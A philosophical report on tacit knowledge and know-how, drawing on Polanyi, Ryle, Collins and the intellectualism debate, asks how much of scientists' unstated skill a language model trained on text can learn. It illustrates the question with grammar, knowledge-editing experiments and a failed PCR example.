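# Tacit knowledge in science and how much of it a model trained on text can learn

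## What tacit knowledge is and what training on text involves

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, or cannot state. A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how. A doctor recognises a disease in a patient that she could not have recognised as a student from a textbook's list of symptoms. Scientists depend on tacit knowledge throughout their work, including when they get an apparatus running, tell a good signal from a bad one or decide which papers to skip. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, has been put into words, formulas or diagrams that a suitably prepared reader can use. The difference matters for language models, which are computer programs that learn mainly from written text, because they would seem unable to learn what scientists never write down. Whether they can learn it depends on what "tacit" means and what training involves.

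The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. He developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and then in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which grew out of lectures he gave at Yale in 1962. He summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Later writers have used the term for several different things. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, relational, somatic and collective, according to why the knowledge stays unstated.

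### What we attend to and what we rely on

Polanyi often used face recognition as an example of tacit knowledge. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers but cannot say how they do it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) points out that any description they gave would usually fit millions of other people equally well. British police at the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but the likeness served only as one clue among others. Even a photograph can be inadequate. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

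Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A carpenter driving a nail attends to the nail while relying on the feeling of the hammer's handle against her palm. Polanyi called her awareness of the nail focal and her awareness of the handle subsidiary, and he held that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to keep playing, and a person who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound loses the sense of what it means. People therefore can't describe what they are aware of in the subsidiary way while they are relying on it, because describing it requires attending to it.

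There is experimental support for the bare fact, if not for the whole theory. In 1949 the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables for brief moments and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, yet under questioning they failed to identify them. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, took this as a striking confirmation that people can learn a regularity without being able to say what they have learned. (Another psychologist, Eriksen, challenged the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960.)

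Polanyi anticipated two objections. The first is that researchers can study a cyclist's movements and identify the muscular acts that keep her upright, so someone can tell how she does it. Polanyi answered that she could ride before anyone studied her, and that learning the acts one by one does not teach a beginner to combine them. The second objection is that instructors do teach skills. In his view, they succeed only because the pupil discovers by his own effort something the teacher could not tell him.

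It remains unclear how strong the "cannot" is. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether the slogan covers what a person cannot say at a particular time or what nobody could ever say. The example of the pianist supports only the first, weaker reading, because he cannot describe his fingering in mid-phrase but may well be able to write it into the score afterwards. The weaker kind of "cannot" is hardly an obstacle for a program that learns from text, since text accumulates over centuries and somebody only needs to have written the knowledge down once.

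### Explicit knowledge needs a reader

Polanyi also concluded that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge", which means that explicit knowledge always depends on tacit knowledge. According to his formula for cycling, a rider who tips to one side by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/α, where *v* is her speed. Knowing this formula doesn't help someone wobbling on a bicycle. Similarly, somebody who has never seen a car can learn the driving manual by heart, but he will still have to match its words to the parts in front of him and practise until he no longer has to focus on the text.

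Collins makes the point more plainly in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He starts with "strings", which are physical things with an order that somebody could use as information, such as ink on a page or vibrations in the air. He avoids the word "symbol" because it already implies an interpretation, and interpretation is what he was trying to explain. A string means nothing until someone interprets it. For example, a page of tensor calculus is explicit knowledge to a physicist but just ink to nearly everybody else. So whether someone can write a piece of knowledge down always depends on the reader. They may be able to write it down for a colleague in the next laboratory but not for a first-year student.

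Thornton thinks it is a mistake to start from strings. Regular drivers have no doubt what a stop sign means, and they don't have to work it out from bare metal. He also accuses Collins of changing the subject from how a person knows a task to how the task itself works. Collins once wrote that an aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all" because a robot with faster reactions might ride by Polanyi's formula. Thornton finds it strange that a robot elsewhere should change whether a human rider's knowledge is tacit. He seems right about the robot, but the point about readers still holds, because Thornton himself would define the explicit as what people can put into words "given a linguistic community".

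### How a language model learns

A language model is an odd sort of reader, because its training begins with strings and nothing else. Engineers collect a very large body of text, the corpus, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a network of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, the weights, and these start out random. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token that did come next and shifts the weights slightly, so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average over the corpus of

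−log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁),

where *w*ₜ is the token at position *t*. If the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; at one in a hundred it is about 4.6. Nobody supplies a rule, about grammar or geography or anything else. The weights simply move in whatever direction lowers the penalty.

Most current models are transformers, a design from 2017. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that their advantage is attention, a mechanism by which the network learns which earlier words to draw on at each point. This lets a word far back in the text affect the prediction of the next word.

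After this stage, a model can continue text, which is not the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. Typically, they have people write good answers to sample requests and train the model to predict those answers, using the same procedure as before on a small, selected corpus. They also show raters pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second network to predict the raters' choices and adjust the model towards answers that this network scores highly.

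A model can also be trained by practising on problems with checkable answers. It generates many attempts at a mathematics problem, for example, a program checks each one, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, AlphaProof, which practised on some eighty million mathematical statements in the formal language Lean. The Lean software checked whether each proof was valid.

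For the purposes of this report, only training by prediction counts as learning from text, including prediction of the specially written answers. Training on raters' preferences also uses text, but the model learns from the raters' choices, and a rater can choose well without being able to say why. A model may therefore acquire some tacit knowledge from its raters that was never in the corpus. Practice against a checker can lead to methods that nobody has written down, because the checker tests only the result. Chuma and colleagues hypothesize that tuning changes how a model uses its stored knowledge but not the knowledge itself. Developers usually release models that have been through several of these stages, so a released model's good score does not by itself show which stage produced it.

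### Unstated does not mean missing from text

Even when scientists can't state a rule they follow, their writing may contain evidence of it, and a model trained on that writing might learn it. Grammar is an example, because fluent writers follow many rules they can't state, and their sentences contain evidence of those rules.

Native English speakers write "Nobody has ever been there" but not "Somebody has ever been there". They accept "Everyone who has ever met her likes her" but not "Someone who has ever met her likes her". They also accept "If you ever go" and "Has she ever gone?" but not "She has ever gone". Asked for the rule, most speakers can only say that the bad sentences sound wrong. The acceptable sentences with "everyone" and "if", and the question, contain no negative word, so the rule can't be the natural first guess that "ever" needs one nearby.

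Linguists eventually found a better rule, which is roughly that "ever" fits where a broader description can be replaced with a narrower one and the sentence must stay true. If nobody has been to France, then nobody has been to Paris, and if everyone who has been to France likes cheese, then so does everyone who has been to Paris. But if somebody has been to France, it doesn't follow that somebody has been to Paris, since that person may have seen only Lyon. The rule still works badly for questions, and linguists still argue about it.

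Suppose a network is trained only to predict the next word. The word "ever" is fairly common after "Nobody has" but hardly ever follows "Somebody has". A network that does not distinguish the two cases assigns poor probabilities in both and is penalised each time. Memorising pairs of words will not fix this, because the word that makes "ever" acceptable can come much earlier in the sentence ("Nobody in the three villages we visited last summer had ever…"), with different nouns and verbs every time. To keep lowering the penalty, the network needs something that works like the rule. The training text contains many examples to learn it from, because writers who could not have stated the rule followed it whenever they used the word.

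There is good evidence that models learn grammar. Budding calls it "fairly robust", citing reviews by Linzen and Baroni and by Mahowald and colleagues. The models probably didn't learn it from linguists' published rules. Those rules are also in the corpus, but they make up a tiny part of it, and a written rule for "ever" probably helps a model write fluent prose about as little as Polanyi's formula helps a cyclist balance.

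In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi describes an apprentice who watches and copies a master and unconsciously picks up the rules of the craft, including those "not explicitly known to the master himself" (quoted in Gulick, *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*). A text corpus offers similar examples, but only of what masters did in writing. Polanyi nevertheless thought computers could not learn this way. He thought the cybernetics of his day assumed that thinking consists of explicitly identifiable steps that a computer could reproduce, and he rejected that assumption. Training by prediction does not depend on it, because nobody identifies the steps. His other objection, that a human mind works and dwells in a body, still applies.

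If one sorts knowledge by its relation to text, and not by what its owner can say, there are four cases.

| Relation to text | Example | What prediction can give a model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated often | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | The fact, in many wordings |
| Statable but rarely stated | One laboratory's pump sticks unless the operator warms the valve | Little, until somebody writes it down |
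| Unstated but traced in text | Where "ever" can go | A working pattern, which the model may or may not be able to state |
| Absent from text | What sets a friend's face apart from a million similar ones | Nothing; it takes images or meeting the friend |

Collins sees no puzzle in knowledge being tacit at one moment and explicit at another. Knowledge of the pump's valve moves to a different row once a technician writes a note about it and enough people copy the note. Traces are the uncertain case, because knowledge leaves one only if it changes what people write, and does so often enough to stand out from everything else that affects their writing. A steady hand leaves no trace in the methods section if a shaky one leads to the same sentence.

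A model can also learn the wrong regularity. Budding describes an image classifier, reported by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that labelled horses correctly by detecting a watermark that happened to appear on the horse pictures in its training set. A model trained on text could likewise learn the phrasing that tends to accompany sound results without learning to tell whether a result is sound.

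### Whether a network can have tacit knowledge

Recovering a pattern may not seem to count as knowing anything, a worry that is older than language models. A reviewer of *The Tacit Dimension* in the *Review of Metaphysics* (1967) objected that Polanyi had assumed without justification that tacit "knowing" is a kind of knowing, when it might be mere patterned behaviour. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a related objection to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had explained human speech by tacit knowledge of grammar. Many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so Quine asked what makes it true that one of them guides a speaker who states none of them.

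Martin Davies, another philosopher, proposed an answer in 1990, and Budding builds on it. Davies placed tacit knowledge between following a stored, explicit rule and merely behaving as if one did. He set three conditions. The first, semantic description, requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something. The second, causal systematicity, requires that when several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism produces the output in every case. The third, syntactic structure, requires the inputs in those pairs to share a physical property that steers them to that mechanism.

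Budding illustrates the conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers but would fail the test of causal systematicity. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by interfering with them, which also provides a reply to Quine. Altering a shared mechanism changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorised sentence changes only one answer.

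Davies himself denied that neural networks qualify. They represent a word as a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern shifts with context, so that "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs a little from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Without a common property in the inputs, he argued, there can be no common mechanism. Budding replies that he asked for too much. Language models turn words into vectors, long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. She argues that closeness can do the steering for which Davies demanded identity. (For a repeated word the concession may not even be needed, since a transformer normally starts from the same vector for "coffee" in both phrases and mixes in the context afterwards.)

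Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the network's internal activity until it lost a correct answer, then restored the activity piece by piece until the answer returned, which pointed to certain middle layers. By changing weights there, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, though neither result was perfect. This is what one would expect if a single mechanism served all the paraphrases. But Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other locations worked about as well, so the tracing step may not reliably find the mechanism. Budding calls the case preliminary, which seems fair.

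Budding's argument settles less about scientists' tacit knowledge than the shared word "tacit" suggests. Davies uses the word to describe how a system holds a piece of knowledge, whereas Polanyi uses it to describe whether a person can put the knowledge into words. The network's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location is tacit in Davies's sense, even though the corpus states that location many times. If Budding is right, her argument answers the blanket objection that a neural network can only conform to rules and never have tacit knowledge of them. But it doesn't show whether a network has learned a judgment that no scientist has put into words. An editing experiment on such a judgment would bear directly on that question, but the edits she relies on all concern facts that people state.

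## Whether knowing how to do research is knowledge of facts

The experiments that made a network place the Eiffel Tower in Rome altered a fact it had learned. Much of what an experienced scientist knows doesn't seem to be knowledge of facts. She knows how to calibrate a detector or find out why an experiment failed, and philosophers call this know-how. They disagree about whether it is a separate kind of knowledge. According to intellectualism, knowing how to do something is just knowing certain facts about how to do it. This view doesn't by itself imply that a book could contain everything a good experimenter knows, or that a language model could learn it all by reading. And if the view is false, it doesn't follow that a model trained on text could learn only facts about research and not how to do it.

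### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) attacked intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts. He imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he can't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle thought that a good experimentalist likewise shows her skill by doing experiments, not by reciting maxims about them. He considered a scientist to be primarily someone who knows how to settle certain kinds of question, since otherwise she could not have discovered any facts.

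An intellectualist might reply that the weak player had the right facts but failed to consider them at the right moment. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, answered that considering a fact is itself something people do well or badly. One can set out the resulting argument, roughly following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, as four premises:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing that something is so.
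2. Whenever a person does something, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
3. To use her knowledge that something is so, she must contemplate that fact.
4. Contemplating a fact is itself doing something.

Suppose a chemist tests a reagent. By premise 2, she uses her knowledge of how to test reagents. By premise 1, this is knowledge of some fact, and by premise 3, she has to contemplate that fact. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to do it, which requires knowing and contemplating a further fact. This series never ends, so she could never test the reagent. Since people do test reagents, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the first.

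Intellectualists usually reject the third premise. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone who automatically turns a doorknob and pushes to leave a room shows that she knows this will open the door, although she doesn't say so to herself. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, also restrict the second premise to intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Similarly, a driver who brakes at a red light need not intend to contemplate the fact that it is red. If contemplation can be unintentional, it needs no know-how and the series stops.

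These replies seem to defeat the numbered argument, but Ryle also asked what makes a person think of the one maxim that fits her problem rather than one of the thousands that don't. She must then apply it to a case that its general wording can't describe in every detail. Weatherson rebuilt the regress on this basis in 2017. Applying the right knowledge can be intelligent even when it is unintentional, as when a driver remembers to check the blind spot. If intelligent performance always draws on know-how, and know-how is always knowledge of facts, then a person must also apply those facts intelligently.

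One reply is that checking the blind spot may be evidence of know-how without know-how guiding it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This stops the series but doesn't explain why the driver thought of the blind spot and not the petrol gauge. Stanley objects instead that Ryle faces the same problem. If using a fact is an action that requires know-how, then using know-how should also be an action that requires know-how.

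Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, puts the regress in terms of written instructions. To follow an assembly manual, a person needs to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If that knowledge always required another manual, nobody could follow the first, so people must have some skills they use without instructions. An intellectualist can accept this by holding that people know facts they never consult. Whether or not the intellectualist is right, the regress supports Polanyi's claim that explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge.

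### The argument from grammar

Stanley and Williamson also argued for their view from ordinary English. "Marie knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Marie knows a fact that answers the question of where she could find one, such as that the station kiosk sells them. "Marie knows how to play the piano" has the same grammatical form, so it should be true if she knows a fact that answers the question of how she herself could play it. One answer is enough, just as a person who knows one recipe knows how to make pasta. They conclude that knowing how to do something is knowing that a particular way of doing it is a way for oneself to do it.

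As it stands, this account makes know-how too easy to get. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." He is right and she believes him. She now knows that this way of swimming is a way for her to swim, but she still doesn't know how to swim.

Stanley and Williamson anticipated this. In their account, quoted in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle only if she also thinks of the relevant fact "under a practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. In *Practical Representation*, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese gives the example of knowing that a table is there by seeing it or by being told. Stanley and Williamson drew an analogy with first-person thought. A shopper who sees on a security screen that someone's bag is leaking sugar behaves differently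 once he realises that he is the person on the screen. Similarly, the swimmer and the beginner may know the same fact, but only the swimmer thinks of it in a way that lets her act on it.

Critics found the practical mode obscure or circular. John Koethe worried in 2002 that it reintroduces know-how under another name. If it is just the way people who know how to swim think about swimming, it can't explain what they know. Stanley later tried to do without it. He suggested that the beginner knows only how she could swim after training, and still needs to know how she could swim in her present physical state. Glick replied in 2015 with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims while her body stays the same. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown. Intellectualists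 therefore seem to need something like the practical mode.

The argument also depends on English. Russian has a verb for knowing how, *umet'*, that never introduces a question or a "that" clause. Russians can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano (using the ordinary verb for knowing) but doesn't *umet'* to play it. Intellectualists answer that the first half is about how people in general play the piano, and the second is about how John himself could play it. This reply may be correct, but it makes the grammar look like a weak guide to what is in John's mind.

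### Pavese's programs

In *Practical Senses* (2015), Pavese tries to explain the practical mode using computer programs as a model. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a given machine can execute and specifies how to combine them. For a machine that can multiply, "multiply 14 by 3" is one such operation, but a machine that can only add needs "add 14 to 14, then add 14 again". Both programs produce 42 by different routes, much as "the morning star" and "the evening star" pick out the same planet in different ways. On Pavese's account, a person represents swimming practically when she represents it through instructions she can carry out, down to the elementary ones.

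This removes some of the mystery. Pavese (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that philosophers already use concepts to explain abilities, since having the concept of red enables a person to tell red from other colours. She sees no reason why practical concepts should not explain skills in the same way. Her account openly brings ability back in, because anyone who represents a task practically must be able to perform it. She avoids Koethe's circle by explaining the ability to do the whole task through abilities to do its parts. But this concedes a good deal to Ryle, since the most basic parts are things the person can simply do.

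Julia Tanney thinks that the whole debate since 2001 has misread Ryle. In *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, a 2026 supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that the regress returns once we ask whether a person has thought of the fact under the *correct* mode. If a mechanism ensures this without any intelligence, she doubts that the fact explains anything. She also distrusts the argument from grammar. We can say equally well that her trained puppy knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should, but nobody thinks he grasps a proposition.

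### Knowing without doing, and doing without believing

Some people seem to know how to do things they can't do. A pianist who loses her arms arguably still knows how to play, and a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she can't perform. Early intellectualists took such cases to show that know-how doesn't require ability. Their opponents reply that the pianist keeps a general ability but has lost the means to exercise it, and that the instructor knows how one does the stunt but not how to do it herself. Pavese, though an intellectualist, now also links know-how to ability, so the two sides no longer divide neatly over these cases.

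Other people can act without seeming to hold any matching belief. Ryle's examples include a clever cook who has never considered any general truths about cooking and a wit who can't give a recipe for his jokes. People also reasoned well before Aristotle wrote down rules of inference. The intellectualist can reply that all these people know the facts implicitly. Ryle called this a "shuffle", because it doesn't explain why someone who did acknowledge the same facts might still perform stupidly. It also becomes hard to say how the belief differs from the skill if a person can believe something that she has never considered and would not recognise when told.

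But ability alone isn't enough for knowing how, either. In an example from Katherine Hawley (2003), Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. He doesn't mind smoke, but she unconsciously taps her cigarette packet whenever she lights up, and the tapping annoys him. She can reliably annoy him, but she doesn't know how to, apparently because she lacks a true belief about what annoys him.

### Finding out why an experiment failed

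Suppose a biologist runs a polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to show up as a band on a gel, and no band appears. This is an ordinary problem, and any laboratory could give her a list of maxims that a student could learn in an afternoon: run a positive control (a DNA sample known to work), change one thing at a time, suspect whatever is new, and start with the explanations that are easiest to test.

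She looks at the gel. The positive control is blank too, so a bad sample would not explain the failure. The DNA fragments of known length that she ran alongside are sharp, so the gel and the stain work. That leaves something the two reactions shared, such as the enzyme or the machine that heats and cools the tubes. Following the maxim "change one thing at a time" would take several more runs. She replaces every reagent at once, because they are cheap and she would rather have a working reaction than find out which one went bad. If this were the third failure in a month, she might well follow the maxim.

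Someone could also write down that reasoning: replace everything when reagents are cheap and you don't need to know the cause. This would make the list longer and better, and troubleshooting guides probably improve this way. But a reader still has to judge whether the reagents are cheap enough and whether she needs to know the cause. So Ryle's point about applying maxims holds here whether or not the four-premise argument succeeds, though it doesn't show that any particular judgment is impossible to write down.

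An intellectualist would say the biologist knows that replacing the reagents is a way for her to get the reaction working, and that she thinks of it practically. Ryle would say she is good at this sort of thing, and that her skill isn't knowledge of a further fact. If a student picked the wrong maxim, the intellectualist would say he lacks a fact or a practical grasp of it, and Ryle would say he lacks a skill. Both would probably have him work through more failed reactions with someone who can tell him where he went wrong.

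### Whether either view limits a model

Even if intellectualism is true, a model may not be able to get the biologist's know-how by reading. The beginner at the pool had the right fact but could not use it, and a model may likewise learn a fact from text without the practical way of thinking about it. Pavese's account gives some idea of where this will happen. A language model can't carry out the instruction "Tighten the cap until it grips", because it produces only text. It may be able to carry out "List what the two failed reactions had in common", depending on the abilities it gained in training. Reading may therefore be enough for only part of the biologist's task.

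Even if Ryle is right, a model may still learn some research skill from text. He thought that people acquire skills through exercises, "corrected by criticisms and inspired by examples and precepts". (Thomas Kuhn later gave solved problems a similar role in the training of scientists.) Training a model to predict text, which corrects it at every word, is more like doing such exercises than memorising a list. When the text is an account of a blank gel, the model has to predict what the biologist did next. It could develop a disposition to pick the fitting maxim this way, and the regress argument doesn't rule that out.

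Ryle distinguished drill, which teaches a circus seal to perform its tricks flawlessly, from training, which teaches a soldier to judge his own performance and correct his mistakes. He also contrasted "museum-possession" of knowledge with "workshop-possession". A man who can recite a list of road distances, but can't use them to work out how far apart two of the places are, has only museum-possession of them. A model that can recite the troubleshooting list might be in the same position. To find out, one would have to give it a failed experiment and see which check it proposes, then give it a result that contradicts its diagnosis and see whether it revises the diagnosis.

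The outcome of such a test depends on whether people who repair experiments write down what they saw and what they did next, and on whether a model learns the connection between the two in training. It doesn't depend on which theory of know-how is true. A model could also do well without being able to run the reaction, because advising is a separate skill that people exercise in words. Ryle made the same distinction between advising and doing when he noted that a person may be a good teacher of something he does badly.

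Whether recent work attributes know-how to neural networks often depends on how strictly it defines the term. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) credits language models with "intellectual powers" in Ryle's sense, arguing that such powers consist in complex, rule-governed performance and require no hidden internal rules. But Ryle's standard was stricter than this, since he held that intelligence requires applying standards as well as meeting them, and he therefore denied it to a trained seal and to a clock that keeps perfect time. Fluent output does not settle whether a model applies standards.

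Thalmann (2026) is more guarded in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. He grants a neural network "thin" know-how, meaning successful performance within the domain of its training. He denies it tacit knowing in Polanyi's fuller sense because it has no body and doesn't mean anything by what it does. He also warns that a network's knowledge isn't tacit just because the network is hard to interpret. These distinctions seem reasonable, but a network with only thin know-how might still find the bad reagent.

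Program code is a harder case because it is text that a computer can execute. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) calls it the first medium in which people write down know-how and the machine that reads it carries it out. It is probably not the first, since punched cards were controlling looms in the early nineteenth century, but the point matters for models that learn from code and write it. If a model writes a working script for analysing data, a computer can run it without anyone interpreting the instructions. The regress ends in operations that the computer is built to perform. A programmer could also turn the biologist's maxims into a script, but a person or another program able to read a gel would have to check whether the control was blank and enter the result.

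## Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins defined three kinds of tacit knowledge, which correspond to different reasons why knowledge goes unstated. For example, a biologist who can rescue a failed reaction may never have told anyone how she does it. Her knowledge may be relational, if nobody has asked her to explain it, or somatic, if her hands do part of the work in a way she has never noticed. It may also be collective, if it depends on what her colleagues would accept as a working reaction, which varies between laboratories. The reason matters for a model trained on text because a determined person could write the knowledge down in some of these cases but not others.

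### Why each kind stays unstated

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could state but hasn't, because of how people happen to deal with one another. Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". A firm may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a learner needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". The technician whose pump sticks unless she warms the valve may not mention it because she has never met anyone who didn't know. A visitor can learn this by asking her, but he can't learn everything that way, since there will always be something that neither of them has noticed. Collins now thinks much of what the early laser builders had to learn from one another in person was relational.

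Somatic tacit knowledge stays unstated because of how human bodies and brains work. Skilled typists, for example, slow down if they think about the rules they first learned. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reports that Collins regarded this as a fact about people rather than typing, because a machine could type quickly by following explicit instructions. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry gives the example of a patient whose rash comes and goes with small changes in her temperature and blood antibodies. She can't tell her doctor exactly when it started, but a machine that measured both could determine this. The example shows the sort of limit Collins has in mind, though it's slightly odd because the patient doesn't seem to know her antibody levels even tacitly.

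On his account, collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it only by taking part in its life. It includes knowing how close to stand to a stranger and when a joke is acceptable. Doctors could follow a written procedure to diagnose Henry's patient, but the procedure depends on her having judged the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor, and that judgment varies between cultures.

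Collins ranks relational knowledge as weak, somatic as medium and collective as strong, according to how much each resists being made explicit. Asking the right question may be enough to make a piece of relational knowledge explicit, while somatic knowledge may require a scientific discovery or a complicated machine. He thinks people can't make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He doesn't claim to have proved this and allows that some genius may explain social life tomorrow.

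Collins's ranking doesn't show how much a language model can learn, because he counts four different things as making knowledge explicit. The philosopher Charles Lowney lists them in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011): giving a longer description, translating the knowledge into another form, building a machine that does the task, and explaining the process scientifically. Collins therefore thought a bicycle-riding robot would make balancing less tacit, even if nobody could learn to balance by reading its program. For a language model, the order of somatic and collective knowledge might even be reversed, since people write a great deal about manners and very little about what their muscles do.

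### Balancing a bicycle and riding it in traffic

Collins used Polanyi's example of the bicycle to separate somatic from collective knowledge. Polanyi's steering formula is useless to a rider only because she would fall over before she finished the calculation. Collins imagined her cycling on the Moon, where weaker gravity would make the bicycle topple slowly enough for her to steer by the formula, as people follow the instructions for assembling a wardrobe. (Toppling time is inversely proportional to the square root of gravity, so the Moon's gravity, a sixth of the Earth's, would give her only about two and a half times as long. Even weaker gravity, such as an asteroid's, would give her more time.) Balancing is tacit for humans because they can't calculate fast enough to stay upright.

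Extra time wouldn't solve a cyclist's problems in traffic. She needs to know whether a driver who slows down is giving way or looking for a house number. If she catches his eye at a junction, he may take it as a request to stop or as permission to go first. These conventions differ between Amsterdam and Beijing, so a rider who moves from one to the other can still balance but has to relearn how to cross a junction. Collins classed this part of cycling as collective tacit knowledge.

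### Repeating a movement and repeating an action

In 1998, Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a related distinction between two types of action. In a mimeomorphic action, people do the same thing by making the same movements. A soldier salutes by raising his hand to his cap in a prescribed way. Anyone who reproduces that movement on parade has reproduced the salute, and a machine could do so too.

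In a polimorphic action, the right movements change with the social setting. (The spelling alludes to *polis*, Greek for "city".) Suppose a chemist greets a colleague on Monday with "Good morning, how was your weekend?" If he repeats it in the same tone when they pass in the corridor ten minutes later, it won't count as a second greeting, and she will think he is joking or unwell. A nod would have been right. If her father died at the weekend, the first greeting was wrong too. A perfect recording of how he greeted her on Monday therefore doesn't specify how to greet her on Tuesday.

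Most jobs involve both types. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks they can't judge how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people expect of bread. Laboratory work seems to divide in the same way. Dispensing fifty microlitres is mimeomorphic, but judging whether two measurements agree well enough to publish is probably polimorphic, because the standards for agreement differ between fields and change over time.

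### The argument from membership of a society

Collins's argument about machines runs roughly as follows:

1. Bodily skills such as balancing and typing are physical processes, and engineers can in principle build machines that achieve the same results, perhaps by other means.
2. In a polimorphic action, the right movements depend on the social setting, and nobody can write rules in advance that settle every case.
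3. People keep track of what is right by living in the society whose conventions are in question.
4. Machines don't live in a society in this way, and nobody knows how to make them do so.
5. So machines could take over somatic knowledge but lack collective knowledge.

Collins uses "society" broadly. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he pictures societies as groups within groups, like the florets of a cauliflower, so that gravitational-wave physicists form a small society inside physics. People form a group in this sense if newcomers have to pick up tacit knowledge to belong. People with brown hair don't qualify, because anyone can pass for one of them by lying about their hair. It is much harder to pass for a physicist when physicists are asking the questions. If the argument works, it therefore applies to scientific judgment as well as to greetings.

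The weak point seems to be that Collins treats somatic and collective knowledge differently. He accepts a machine balancing a bicycle in its own way, provided it stays upright. Turner's *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the tacit puts this as the claim that a machine can substitute for a person even if the underlying causes differ. But then it isn't obvious why a machine must acquire collective knowledge as people do, by living in a society, when it might achieve the same results by some other means.

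Collins replies that falling over is the same in every country, so an engineer building a bicycle robot has a fixed target, whereas someone building a greeting machine does not, because the community decides what counts as a greeting and keeps changing it. This is a good reply to programmers who wrote their rules in advance, as most did when Collins developed the argument. It's less convincing against a machine that keeps learning from the community, because its target would change with the community's conventions. Collins now accepts that recent systems undergo "something much closer to human socialisation", but he still thinks language models lack the upbringing on which human moral understanding rests.

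### Objections from Polanyi's side

Lowney objects that Collins treats the body too much like a machine. A fighter may respond well to a strike he has never faced, and it isn't clear whether a jazz musician's next chord comes from her fingers or her culture. Lowney thinks Collins hides this creativity by grouping bodily skills with copy-typing, where the whole aim is to reproduce something, and even with a sieve that sorts stones.

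Collins replies that Lowney has mistaken kinds of knowledge for kinds of activity. A fighter uses collective knowledge as well as somatic knowledge. He could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, but this wouldn't be a right move, because the community of fighters decides which moves are right. Collins seems right about what counts as a good strike, but his reply doesn't explain how the fighter's body finds a new one. He could add that machines can produce novelty too. Programs that learn chess by playing millions of games against themselves find strong moves that nobody taught them. Lowney's examples would count against Collins only if bodily creativity were beyond any machine, and they don't show that it is.

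Writers often make the mistake of assigning a whole activity to one kind of tacit knowledge. Lowney gives a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge. In a review, Taber (2013) treats the craft knowledge that limits the spread of laboratory techniques as collective. Collins would say that both crafts contain all three kinds and that someone has to separate them piece by piece. He admits that he mixed them up in his own earlier writings. He thinks people overlooked the division for so long because the three kinds feel the same to a learner, who in each case needs contact with someone who has the knowledge.

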